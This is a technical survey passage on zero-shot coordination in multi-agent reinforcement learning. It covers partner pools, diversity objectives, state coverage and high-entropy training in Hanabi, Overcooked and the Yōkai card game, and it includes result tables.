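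The learner's score with future partners rose at the start of each stage and then fell. Nekoei and colleagues suspect that it first learned skills useful with any partner and then overfitted to the current one. If so, shorter stages might prepare it better for new partners.

### Results with unseen agents

Nekoei and colleagues also compared their learners with SAD agents. In the table, "own method" means other agents trained by the same method, and "mixed agents" means the 20 unseen agents. The starting scores are calculated from the reported changes.

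| Agent | Self-play | Own method | Mixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.85 | 7.70 | 14.60 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 24.14 | 10.10 | 16.09 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 23.57 | 20.97 | 18.51 |
| SAD with both | 23.40 | 21.23 | 17.77 |
| IQL, before lifelong training | 23.89 | 8.67 | 8.23 |
| IQL, after replay | 20.91 | 15.73 | 16.32 |
| IQL, all partners at once | 20.93 | 16.05 | 17.88 |
| IQL with auxiliary task, before | 23.80 | 21.05 | 17.84 |
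| IQL with auxiliary task, after replay | 22.34 | 20.90 | 19.17 |

The best lifelong learner scored 19.17 with the mixed agents, compared with 17.77 for SAD with Other-Play and the auxiliary task. But it had scored 17.84 before training with its first partner, so lifelong training added only 1.33 points. SAD with the auxiliary task alone scored within 0.7 points of the best lifelong learner.

Lifelong training helped the plain IQL learner far more, raising its score from 8.23 to 16.32. Nekoei and colleagues had picked the IQL agent with the lowest cross-play score, so it had a lot of room to improve. Even after this training, it scored below both SAD versions with the auxiliary task.

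The comparison favored the SAD agents in one respect, because for each SAD method the table shows only the agent, out of ten, that did best with the mixed agents. The average agent scored 17.08 for SAD with both additions and 17.01 for SAD with the auxiliary task, about two points below the best lifelong learner.

However, the mixed agents partly resembled the learner's training partners. Six of the 20 were trained with the same three methods, and all 20 came from closely related Q-learning programs. The tests included no people. Coordinating with a wider range of partners can be much harder. In their 2023 follow-up on few-shot coordination, Nekoei and colleagues paired an Off-Belief Learning agent with agents trained by IQL and VDN, with and without Other-Play, and none of the pairs averaged more than 9 points.

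Both replay learners became worse at self-play, the plain one by almost 3 points and the one with the auxiliary task by about 1.5. This loss matters if several copies of an agent have to work together, but matters little if the agent will play only with unfamiliar partners.

The experiment also leaves out the standard zero-shot pairing, in which both designers use the same learning rule. The "own method" column pairs a lifelong learner with ordinary IQL agents rather than a second lifelong learner. Two designers would probably train with different partners in a different order, and Nekoei and colleagues leave the effect of order to future work.

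### Does it need no additional assumptions?

Nekoei and colleagues write that their agents coordinate well with unseen agents "without any additional assumptions made by previous works". They mean that the learner does not need a list of symmetries, as Other-Play does, or a view of its partner's intended moves, which SAD provides during training. But in their comparison of methods, they list the need for pre-trained agents as a limitation of lifelong training. They also list a limitation of the best learner, which needed the true identities of its cards for the auxiliary task, though only during pre-training.

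Nekoei and colleagues also found pre-training crucial for giving the learner basic knowledge of Hanabi, and they describe starting from random weights as very hard.

Two of the five hard partners and two of the easy ones had trained with Other-Play, which uses the game's known symmetries. The other three hard partners were plain VDN agents. Nekoei and colleagues excluded agents that used SAD or the auxiliary task to keep the later comparison fair.

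The whole pool relied on such aids much more. Other-Play, SAD and the auxiliary task each appear in four of the ten methods. Only plain IQL and plain VDN, which account for 20 of the 100 agents, use none of them. But most of the other 80 agents served only for comparison and testing, so they don't count against the claim.

The learner's own training therefore does not require knowledge of the game's symmetries, but the experiment does not show that the result would hold without partners whose designers knew them. Repeating the hard task with five plain IQL and VDN partners would settle this.

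### What the pool costs

Published training times for similar agents give a rough idea of the compute needed to train the pool. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 72 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores and two GPUs, or 144 GPU-hours per agent. At that rate, 100 agents would take 14,400 GPU-hours, or 300 days on one such machine. The later program that Hu and colleagues used for Off-Belief Learning trained strong self-play agents in 40 hours on three GPUs, which would reduce the total to 12,000 GPU-hours.

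One lifelong learner needs far fewer agents. Training the learner and five partners would take between 720 and 864 GPU-hours, still more than twice the roughly 288 for a complete run of k-level reasoning. The lifelong stage itself needs comparatively little training, at most a billion steps for five partners, while Hu and Foerster report billions of samples for their agents. But a designer who trains only five partners cannot choose the least compatible ones from a larger pool.

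Researchers working on Hanabi can avoid most of this training by using the trained agents included in chandar-lab's code release, *Lifelong Hanabi*. A designer working on a new game has no such pool to download.

A pool's size also doesn't show how much a learner can gain from it. The 2023 follow-up measures diversity by dividing the partners' average cross-play score with each other by 25, the maximum score, and subtracting the result from one. Diversity is therefore 0 if every pair scores perfectly and 1 if no pair scores at all. Three sets of five agents had diversities of 0.48, 0.62 and 0.78, though all were about equally strong with their best partners.

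### Later work on learning in sequence

Several later studies of continual cooperation change the task instead of the partner. *From General Relation Patterns to Task-Specific Decision-Making in Continual Multi-Agent Coordination* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) protects what a team has learned about how its members interact as it moves to new tasks. *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of team skills from recorded games.

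Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, also trained an agent on a sequence of partners, but their program, Macop, creates new partners that the agent cannot yet work with. The agent's network has a shared body and several output layers, called heads, for different kinds of teammate. On a fixed sequence of teammates in a StarCraft battle, learning to play with new teammates lowered a rescaled score with earlier ones by 1.24 under plain training, 1.02 under EWC, 0.50 under a replay method and 0.02 under Macop. EWC helped little here, although it was the best sequential method in Hanabi by average score. Macop is not a zero-shot method, because it has to try out all its heads in a few games with a new teammate before it picks one.

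*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on the cooking game Overcooked, includes the most detailed later test of forgetting. One agent trains with eight fixed partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. The first three are trained agents chosen to be incompatible with one another, and the other five follow simple programs, including one that only handles onions and one that never moves.

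In the kitchen that Tomilin and colleagues examined most closely, agents using plain training, online EWC and a related method learned to play with each new partner about equally well. Under plain training, the agent's score with a partner collapsed almost as soon as training with the next one began. Under the other two methods, the agent kept much of that score, and its scores with the earliest partners stayed high long afterwards. But the benchmark identifies the current task for the agent, and the partner experiment measures only how well the agent remembers partners it has trained with.

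A sequence of five or ten partners may also be too short to rank the methods. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the partner, offline and online EWC averaged similar scores over ten kitchens, 1.60 and 1.55, where 1 is the best a single cook could do. Over 100 kitchens, offline EWC fell to 0.23 because its penalties accumulate until the network can hardly learn anything new, while online EWC fell only to 1.45.

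They also found that a team can keep a steady score while changing how it works. After learning more easy kitchens, teams trained with online EWC had lost little of their score in the earlier ones (0.06 on the forgetting scale), but the difference between the two cooks' behaviour had shrunk much more (0.28). Conventions in Hanabi could change in a similar way while scores stay steady.

Some of the researchers behind Lifelong Hanabi have since tried to train an agent without the pool of partners. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) describe the game and its moves to the agent in text and train it by self-play alone. They report that it cooperates with agents trained by other algorithms, including some that cannot cooperate with one another. Because the text format stays much the same when players are added, one agent can also learn the two- to five-player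 versions of the game together.

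## Training with partner pools and environments made for diversity

The learner in Lifelong Hanabi had to work with whatever conventions its partners happened to have, but designers can also create partners specifically for training. They usually generate a pool of partners that differ from one another, freeze them, and then train a single agent as the best response to all of them. This second stage works like symmetry-breaking augmentation without the relabelling, and it also rewards the agent for observing its partner and adapting.

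Most of this work uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks in a small grid-shaped kitchen put ingredients in pots, plate the finished soup and deliver it. Both cooks see the whole kitchen and receive the same reward for each delivery. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the game as a test of cooperation with people. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but much worse when paired with a program that imitated a person.

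### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a simple way to fill the pool. The method trains 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds and keeps three snapshots of each: the untrained network, the network when it first earns about half its final reward, and the finished agent. Agents trained from different seeds learn different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen, and the snapshots add partners of different skill levels without extra training.

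The snapshots turned out to matter most. The table gives average deliveries per game with three kinds of unseen partner:

| Unseen partner | All snapshots | Finished agents only | Finished agents, four network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Varying the network design recovered some of the performance lost when the pool held only fully trained agents, but it gave no benefit when the pool included all the snapshots.

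Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with a model that imitated human play ($p < 0.001$ in each case). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, though only narrowly over the agent trained with human data ($p = 0.047$). The human model used to train that last agent was based on only half of 25 recorded games, so the result does not show that human data is of little use.

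The players' movements suggest why the snapshots helped. People stood still much of the time, which the weaker agents in the pool also did but fully trained agents rarely do. In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

Partners taken from different random seeds and training snapshots do not have different preferences, because every run maximizes the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every self-play partner cooks onions. A person who dislikes onions may still cook tomatoes, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent then ruins the soup.

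### Rewarding partners for being incompatible

Separate seeds produce different conventions only by luck. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, instead make difference part of the training goal. Their method, LIPO, trains all the partners together and rewards each for scoring well with its own teammate and badly with everyone else's. Each joint policy $\pi_A$ in the population $\mathcal{P}$ maximizes

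$$J_{SP}(\pi_A) - \lambda_{XP} \max_{\pi_B \in \mathcal{P},\ \pi_B \neq \pi_A} J_{XP}(\pi_A, \pi_B)$$

$J_{SP}$ is the self-play score, $J_{XP}$ is the cross-play score, and $\lambda_{XP}$ sets the weight on incompatibility. Because of the maximum, training pushes each policy to become less compatible with whichever other policy it currently works with best.

In the ten-lever game with ten policies and $\lambda_{XP} = 0.5$, a policy scores $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ on a full-point lever that another policy already uses, and 1 on an unused one. Once nine policies have taken the nine full-point levers, the tenth does best on the odd lever, where it scores 0.9. Policies trained with ordinary self-play never choose that lever.

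Charakorn and colleagues tested LIPO in several games with more than one solution and found that it discovered more of the solutions, including inferior ones, than earlier diversity methods did. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, one run produced eight agents with six different preferences, such as chopped onion or tomato and carrot salad. Generalist agents trained with such populations were more robust. Two partners can behave differently and still be compatible, for instance by taking different routes to the same place, so LIPO also uses a training term that encourages variation within each policy.

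### Sabotage

A policy can also get a low cross-play score without having a different convention. Suppose two pairs of cooks use the same efficient routine, but the cooks in one pair start every game by stepping back and forth. Each of them then makes soup as usual if its partner did the same, and otherwise blocks the only doorway until time runs out. The pair's self-play score hardly changes, but its cross-play score drops to zero, so it counts as a new strategy under the objective.

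*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) found that training for incompatibility in Hanabi leads to policies that use their opening moves to detect whether they are in self-play, which researchers call a handshake. An agent trained as a best response to these policies learns their handshakes, which unfamiliar partners will not use. Charakorn and colleagues concede that their objective gives agents an incentive to act adversarially towards partners who behave differently, and that such agents might be unsuitable for playing with people. However, they expected an agent trained with these adversarial partners to become more accommodating.

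*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which adds "mixed play" to the objective to discourage sabotage. Some training games begin from a position reached by a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, and from there each agent has to score as well as it can with its own teammate. An agent can then no longer safely treat a missed handshake as a signal to start sabotaging. In a user study in Overcooked, only the agent trained on CoMeDi's conventions beat the average of 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner ($p = 0.045$). The agents that did not beat it included one trained on conventions found without mixed play.

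Rewarding genuine incompatibility between policies can still select the wrong pool. In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023), players must meet in a corner of a grid, and a good pool has one policy for each of the four corners. LIPO's objective gives that pool a value of $36 - 48\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on incompatibility. A pool with two policies for each of only two corners gets $40 - 40\alpha$, which is higher for every positive $\alpha$. An agent trained on this second pool would have no practice with partners who go to the other two corners.

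### Unfamiliar states

All these methods assume that agents fail with new partners because they have not encountered enough conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unfamiliar situations, the other cause Lupu and colleagues had named, are to blame. Even a partner with much the same plan can create such situations by moving slightly differently or acting at slightly different times.

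Their Button Game, a variant of the Cat and Dog game, separates the two causes. Alice sees the pet and presses one of many buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always identify the animal from the bulb's number, so the players need no convention. Self-play agents still failed with partners they had not trained with, because each Bob had only seen the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

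For Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues paired ten agents in every combination and saved every tenth state from their games. Each agent then continued self-play from these saved states. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training without increasing the total number of steps. The agents never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, saved positions | Cross-play, saved positions |
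|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

Two of the five kitchens already had almost no gap. In Forced Coordination, the saved positions closed nearly all of the gap. In the other two kitchens, cross-play scores more than doubled, but gaps of 44 and 71 points remained. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the failures and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

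The procedure is more useful for diagnosis than as a training method, because it needs simulator access and the saved positions came from games between the same agents that later met in the test. It also affects how to read the Fictitious Co-Play results. Untrained and half-trained partners also lead an agent into unusual positions, and Strouse and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the benefit of seeing those positions from the benefit of practicing with partners of different skill levels.

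OvercookedV2, the replacement benchmark, limits what each cook can see and hides information such as the current recipe from one of them. Some kitchens require the cooks to show each other what to make or to agree on signals during the game. Covering more states in training was not enough to solve these kitchens. Other-Play improved some scores, but every method that Gessler and colleagues tried struggled in many of the new kitchens, especially where the cooks had to agree on a protocol during play.

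### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, an agent could meet them without a pool of partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, train one agent by self-play on a new task every game. With $\pi_C$ for the agent's policy, $\mathcal{M}$ for the range of tasks and $J_m$ for the score on task $m$, the objective is

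$$J(\pi_C) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\; J_m(\pi_C, \pi_C)$$

Cross-Environment Cooperation was first tested on a small grid where two agents must reach different green squares. A self-play pair learns a fixed habit, such as red going up and blue going down. A Fictitious Co-Play agent can learn to go up when its partner goes down, but it failed when the squares moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation moves the agents and the squares before every game, so the agents can't rely on habits tied to particular positions.

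Jha and colleagues then tested the agent with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had left out of its training. A perfect partner would lose 3 points on the way to its square and then gain 2 points in each of the remaining 97 steps, scoring $(97 \times 2 - 3)/200 = 0.955$ of the scale's maximum. The agent reached 0.931, using the same computation as ordinary self-play on a single layout.

Jha and colleagues wrote a generator for Overcooked that can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ solvable kitchens, and trained every method for three billion steps. In games with people, their new agents scored higher than population-based ones, and participants rated them above all others as partners. Jha and colleagues conclude that training on varied tasks teaches agents general norms of cooperation. But random kitchens also expose agents to a great many positions, so the results fit Gessler and colleagues'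 explanation equally well.

The method replaces the pool of partners with a generator of solvable tasks. Building a generator is practical for kitchens laid out on a grid, but a designer preparing agents for one fixed game or site may have nothing to vary.

### Blocking states

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get some of this variety without changing the environment. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, picks a state and penalizes the partner for coming near it:

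$$\tilde R = R - \alpha \sum_{\tilde s \in \tilde S} \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde s \rVert + \epsilon}$$

$\tilde S$ is the set of blocked states, usually just one, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A cook who has to avoid a corner of the kitchen finds another route, as if a wall stood there. One network plays all the partners because it receives the blocked states as an input. The agent to be deployed trains alongside this network, half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with one of these partners. It earns the ordinary reward and does not observe which states its partner is avoiding. The objective does not reward partners for failing with strangers, so they have no incentive to develop handshakes.

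Blocking an essential state, such as the one in which a cook picks up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates the loss in value from blocking a state, $\Delta V(\tilde s)$, and draws states to block with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\, \Delta V(\tilde s))$. It raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training, so it gradually blocks states with a larger loss less often.

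Kang and colleagues first used a game in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. There are $4! = 24$ ways to assign the goals. State-Blocked Coordination scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 and 236, and plain self-play 990 and 77. Cross-play scores in Overcooked were closer:

| Kitchen | Self-play training | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Cooperation | State-Blocked Coordination |
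|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 251 | 493 |

Without the blocked partners, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. In a study where 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, the method scored highest in all five kitchens and led to the fewest collisions per delivery.

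The comparison favours the new method in some ways. Kang and colleagues tuned its two main settings separately for each kitchen. Their version of Fictitious Co-Play saved snapshots after 10, 20 and 30 million steps, which leaves out the untrained partner that Strouse and colleagues included. Cross-Environment Cooperation, which trained one agent for all kitchens while the other methods trained a new agent for each, scored below Fictitious Co-Play in four of the five kitchens. Jha and colleagues found the opposite, and the two studies differ in too many ways to show why. Both of Kang and colleagues' games are fully visible to every player, so the results do not show whether blocking states helps when partners have to interpret each other's signals.

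### Keeping more than one response

A varied pool is of little use if the best response to it is a compromise that suits nobody particularly well. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* trains several specialists instead. It starts by measuring how similar each two partner teams $A$ and $B$ are:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\,J_{XP}(\pi_A, \pi_B)}{J_{SP}(\pi_A) + J_{SP}(\pi_B)}$$

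If two teams each score 200 with their own members and 50 in each of the two mixed pairings, their similarity is $100/400 = 0.25$. A clustering program groups similar teams, and each group gets its own best response.

During a game, the agent has to work out which group its partner belongs to. One network for each group predicts what a partner of that type would intend to do next, such as pick up an onion. Another network, trained on all the groups, predicts what the current partner intends to do next from what it has done so far. The agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions are closest to this general network's. It starts with a random specialist because it hasn't yet seen its partner act.

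Trained with ten partners and tested with ten unseen ones, this method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. However, the unseen partners had the same kind of training as the pool. Designers also have to define the possible intentions. The main version used 44, but lists of 11 and 6 worked about as well.

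Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, let their specialists vote. They start from the fact that designers with the same goal may train for it differently. Deliveries are rare early in training, so designers usually add small rewards for useful steps such as filling a pot:

$$R = R_{\text{delivery}} + \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Each $f_k$ is one such step and $w_k$ is its weight. Two carmakers might similarly put different weights on speed and safety.

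Powell and colleagues chose ten sets of six weights and trained a population for each, using the trajectory-diversity method by Lupu and colleagues. Each population yields one best response, and at every step the final agent takes the action that most of the ten choose. Its test partners came from an ordinary training method with random weights. The table gives the average reward from deliveries:

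| Kitchen | One response | Ten votes, same weights | Ten votes, evenly spread weights | Ten votes, weights predicted to work well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 131.4 | 123.2 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 69.7 | 78.5 |

Varying the weights raised the score by 62% to 119% over voting with the same weights. Voting alone had already more than tripled the score in the first kitchen, so comparing against the single response would overstate the effect of diversity.

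Wider variety did not always give better results. The predicted weights covered only 63% of the possible range but did about as well as the evenly spread weights, which covered 97%. Random weights covered 92% and did worse than both in every kitchen. A small network trained on 41 earlier training results made the predictions, whereas spreading the weights evenly needs no earlier runs.

### What a larger pool costs and returns

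Strouse and colleagues varied the number of self-play runs in the pool and tested each agent with their imitation of human play. Each run takes a billion steps, which gives the training cost in the third column. The last column shows how many pairings a method would have to play if it compared every partner with every other, $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ partners:

| Self-play runs | Deliveries | Steps to train the partners | Pairings |
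|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | 4 billion | 6 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 8 billion | 28 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 16 billion | 120 |
| 32 | 10.6 | 32 billion | 496 |
| 64 | 10.4 | 64 billion | 2,016 |
| 128 | 10.8 | 128 billion | 8,128 |

Training each partner took at least three days on one GPU, so 32 partners required at least 96 GPU-days and 128 required at least 384. The last increase, from 32 to 128 partners, added 0.2 deliveries, well within the margin of error.

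Fictitious Co-Play trains its partners without pairing them with each other. LIPO has to pair its partners throughout training, and according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), training them all at once can also make learning unstable. CoMeDi trains partners one at a time, which is more stable, but each new partner still has to play with all the earlier ones. Clustering partners by similarity requires pairing them only once, after they have finished training.

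Adding more runs helps less and less, partly because new runs tend to repeat conventions that earlier runs found. In the game with four goals, if a run were equally likely to settle on any of the 24 assignments, ten runs would cover about eight of them on average, 32 runs about 18, and 128 runs nearly all.

Training only one best response can also limit performance. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit and tested with 25 unseen partners. Both the specialists and a single best response improved as the pool grew, but the single response improved less. Some of the plateau that Strouse and colleagues observed may therefore come from training only one response. Grouping the partners takes 2,775 pairings for a pool of 75, compared with 45 for a pool of ten.

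*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) fits a generative model to the behaviour of existing agents or people, then draws new partners from it instead of training more. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the method took about twice as long as Fictitious Co-Play and scored lower in cross-play in all five kitchens.

They also timed the other methods on the same hardware. State-Blocked Coordination averaged 2 hours 27 minutes per kitchen, Fictitious Co-Play 3 hours 12 minutes and plain self-play 1 hour 33 minutes. Cross-Environment Cooperation took 44 hours 15 minutes, but that one run covered every kitchen. At these rates, it takes less total time than Fictitious Co-Play if a designer needs agents for 14 or more kitchens.

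Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may require unrealistically large pools. With eight agents and eight goals instead of four, there would be 40,320 assignments to cover.

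## High-entropy training in Hanabi, and the Yōkai test of whether success carries over

The highest published cross-play score in two-player Hanabi comes from a method that needs no partner pool. Forkel and Foerster (2025), in *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*, trained agents by ordinary self-play with independent PPO. They mainly changed the size of the reward for keeping choices random. They measured cross-play between agents trained with different seeds of their own program.

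### Rewarding randomness

The reward depends on the policy's entropy, or unpredictability. For a player who pulls the left of two levers with probability $p$ and otherwise the right, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is 0.69 when both levers are equally likely, 0.33 when the player pulls one of them 90% of the time, and 0 when the choice is certain. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\tau_t$ for the history up to step $t$, each training update moves the parameters in the direction

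$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_t))\Big]$$

The first term raises the score and the second raises the entropy of each choice. The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. An agent gains nothing by steering the game towards situations where it will later act at random.

The lever game shows how this discourages arbitrary conventions. Suppose two players earn 1 point for pulling the same one of two levers, and one player pulls the left lever 51% of the time. The left lever is then worth 0.02 more to the other player, whose best choice under the entropy reward is to pull it with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.02/\alpha})$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, that probability is 55%. The first player then does best to pull the left lever 73% of the time, and the small preference grows into a convention. If $\alpha$ is 1, the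 second player pulls the left lever only 50.5% of the time, and the preference dies out. A small preference grows only if $\alpha$ is below 0.5.

A private code in Hanabi could begin in the same way, with a slight tendency to play the newest card after a red hint. The agents choose at random only during training. In the tests they always take the most probable action, so the randomness does little harm as long as the best action is still the most probable one after training.

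In an expanded version of the paper, Forkel and colleagues prove that every game with finitely many states and steps has a threshold for $\alpha$ above which training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes a policy stored as a table and exact gradients. An earlier version also covered noisy gradients, but they found a mistake in that part and now only conjecture that the result holds there. The theorem does not show that the policy plays well.

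### Settings and scores

To choose the coefficient, Forkel and Foerster tried ten values from the usual 0.01 up to 0.10. Their rule is to take the lowest value at which cross-play catches up with self-play, and 0.05 gave the best cross-play. They then trained new agents at that value, so that lucky seeds in the search would not inflate the result. For five players they used 0.08. The last column of the table is for a network that processes public and private information in separate streams:

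| Players | Self-play, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | Cross-play, $\alpha$ = 0.01 | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy | Cross-play, two-stream network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 23.59 |

High-entropy training does much better than ordinary settings with four or five players, where every member of the team comes from a different training run. Its lead over Off-Belief Learning is small. In the three-player game, Forkel and colleagues' version of Off-Belief Learning scored 24.47, between the scores of the two high-entropy networks.

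Entropy was not the only setting that mattered. PPO judges a move partly by the rewards that followed and partly by the estimate of a second network, the critic. A number called $\lambda_{GAE}$ controls the mix, with higher values giving more weight to the actual rewards. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 in the two-player game, the results were:

| $\lambda_{GAE}$ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
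| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

Forkel and Foerster suggest that a critic's errors can favour one of several symmetric options and push the agent towards a convention. Relying on actual rewards avoids this, but those rewards are noisy, and agents trained with the GAE parameter λ set to 1.0 played badly with every partner.

Memory helped too. Recurrent networks, which keep a memory of the game, did much better in cross-play than networks that saw only the latest observation and the partner's last action. In 2019, however, Bard and colleagues found that their agents with short memories were more compatible, so a short memory does not reliably prevent private codes.

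The size of the entropy effect in the two-player game is uncertain. At the usual coefficient of 0.01, one set of four runs scored 15.45 in cross-play, and another set with the same listed settings scored 22.78. Runs with the higher coefficient scored 24.45, so the apparent gain is 9.00 points over the first set but only 1.67 over the second.

High-entropy training needs no list of symmetries, resettable simulator or hierarchy of agents, but it does need a search for the right settings. Testing ten entropy coefficients with four seeds each takes forty runs of more than 40 hours, or over 1,600 GPU-hours in total. A designer who already knows a good value needs only one run. Agents trained with different coefficients also cooperated well if all the coefficients were high enough, so designers would not have to agree on an exact number.

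### Where high entropy fails

Forkel and Foerster give a one-move game in which two players earn 3 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and 0 otherwise. Strangers should choose the third. High-entropy training makes the first two actions equally likely and the third less likely, so the trained agents pick between the first two at random and average 1.5 points.

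This happens because a high entropy reward prepares an agent for a partner that is close to random. With a fully random partner, the first two actions each earn 1 point on average and the third earns 2/3. The level-1 agent in k-level reasoning makes the same mistake in the ten-lever game. Other-Play finds the third action if it is given the symmetry.

In a version of the Cat and Dog game where revealing the pet takes 3 points off the score, Alice revealed it and Bob guessed correctly at entropy coefficients of 8.1 and above, for a total of 7. At extremely high coefficients, however, she ended the game for 1 point, because Bob's guesses had become too unreliable in training. When revealing the pet takes off 8 points, it is still the best plan for strangers, with a total of 2, but no coefficient produced it. Forkel and Foerster conclude that high entropy works best when agents lose little by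 giving up arbitrary conventions, and in Hanabi they lose almost nothing.

High entropy also gives agents no way to choose among options that stay identical throughout a game. Benintendi and colleagues see this limit in every method that only suppresses arbitrary conventions. Outside Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues also closed the gap in Overcooked's Cramped Room, but Gessler and colleagues had already found almost no gap there.

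### The game of Yōkai

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark based on a cooperative card game, because Hanabi no longer left much room for improvement. In the smallest version, nine cards in three colours lie face down in a square. The players must move them so that the cards of each colour form a connected group.

On each turn, a player does the following:

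1. Look at two cards privately.
2. Move one card, keeping all nine connected by their sides.
3. Turn over a hint card, or place one that is already face up on a card.

A hint card shows one or two colours, so a card with a red-and-blue hint might be either colour. The rules also allow wrong hints. Once a card has a hint on it, nobody can look at that card or move it again.

A player may end the game at the start of a turn instead of looking at cards. If the colours are sorted, the team earns 5 points for each hint card still face down and 2 for each one turned over but not placed. Each placed hint earns 1 point if correct and loses 1 if wrong. A two-player team has four hint cards, so it can earn up to 20 points by stopping immediately, but only 4 by placing every hint correctly. If the colours are not sorted, the team loses and earns nothing.

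Players therefore have to decide when they know enough to stop, though neither has seen the whole board. Suppose Alice knows one card is blue and sees Bob look at another card and move it next to the blue one. She can infer that Bob's card is also blue if he moves cards for the reasons she expects. She must also remember which card is which as the cards move around. In Hanabi, by contrast, hints are always true, each card keeps its place in a player's hand, and nobody has to decide when to end the game.

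### Results in Yōkai

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 seeds per method. To separate coordination from memory, they kept showing each agent the colours of cards it had already seen. The table gives the two-player scores and how often the team won when an agent ended the game early:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Early endings won, self-play | Early endings won, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
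| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 89% | 78% |

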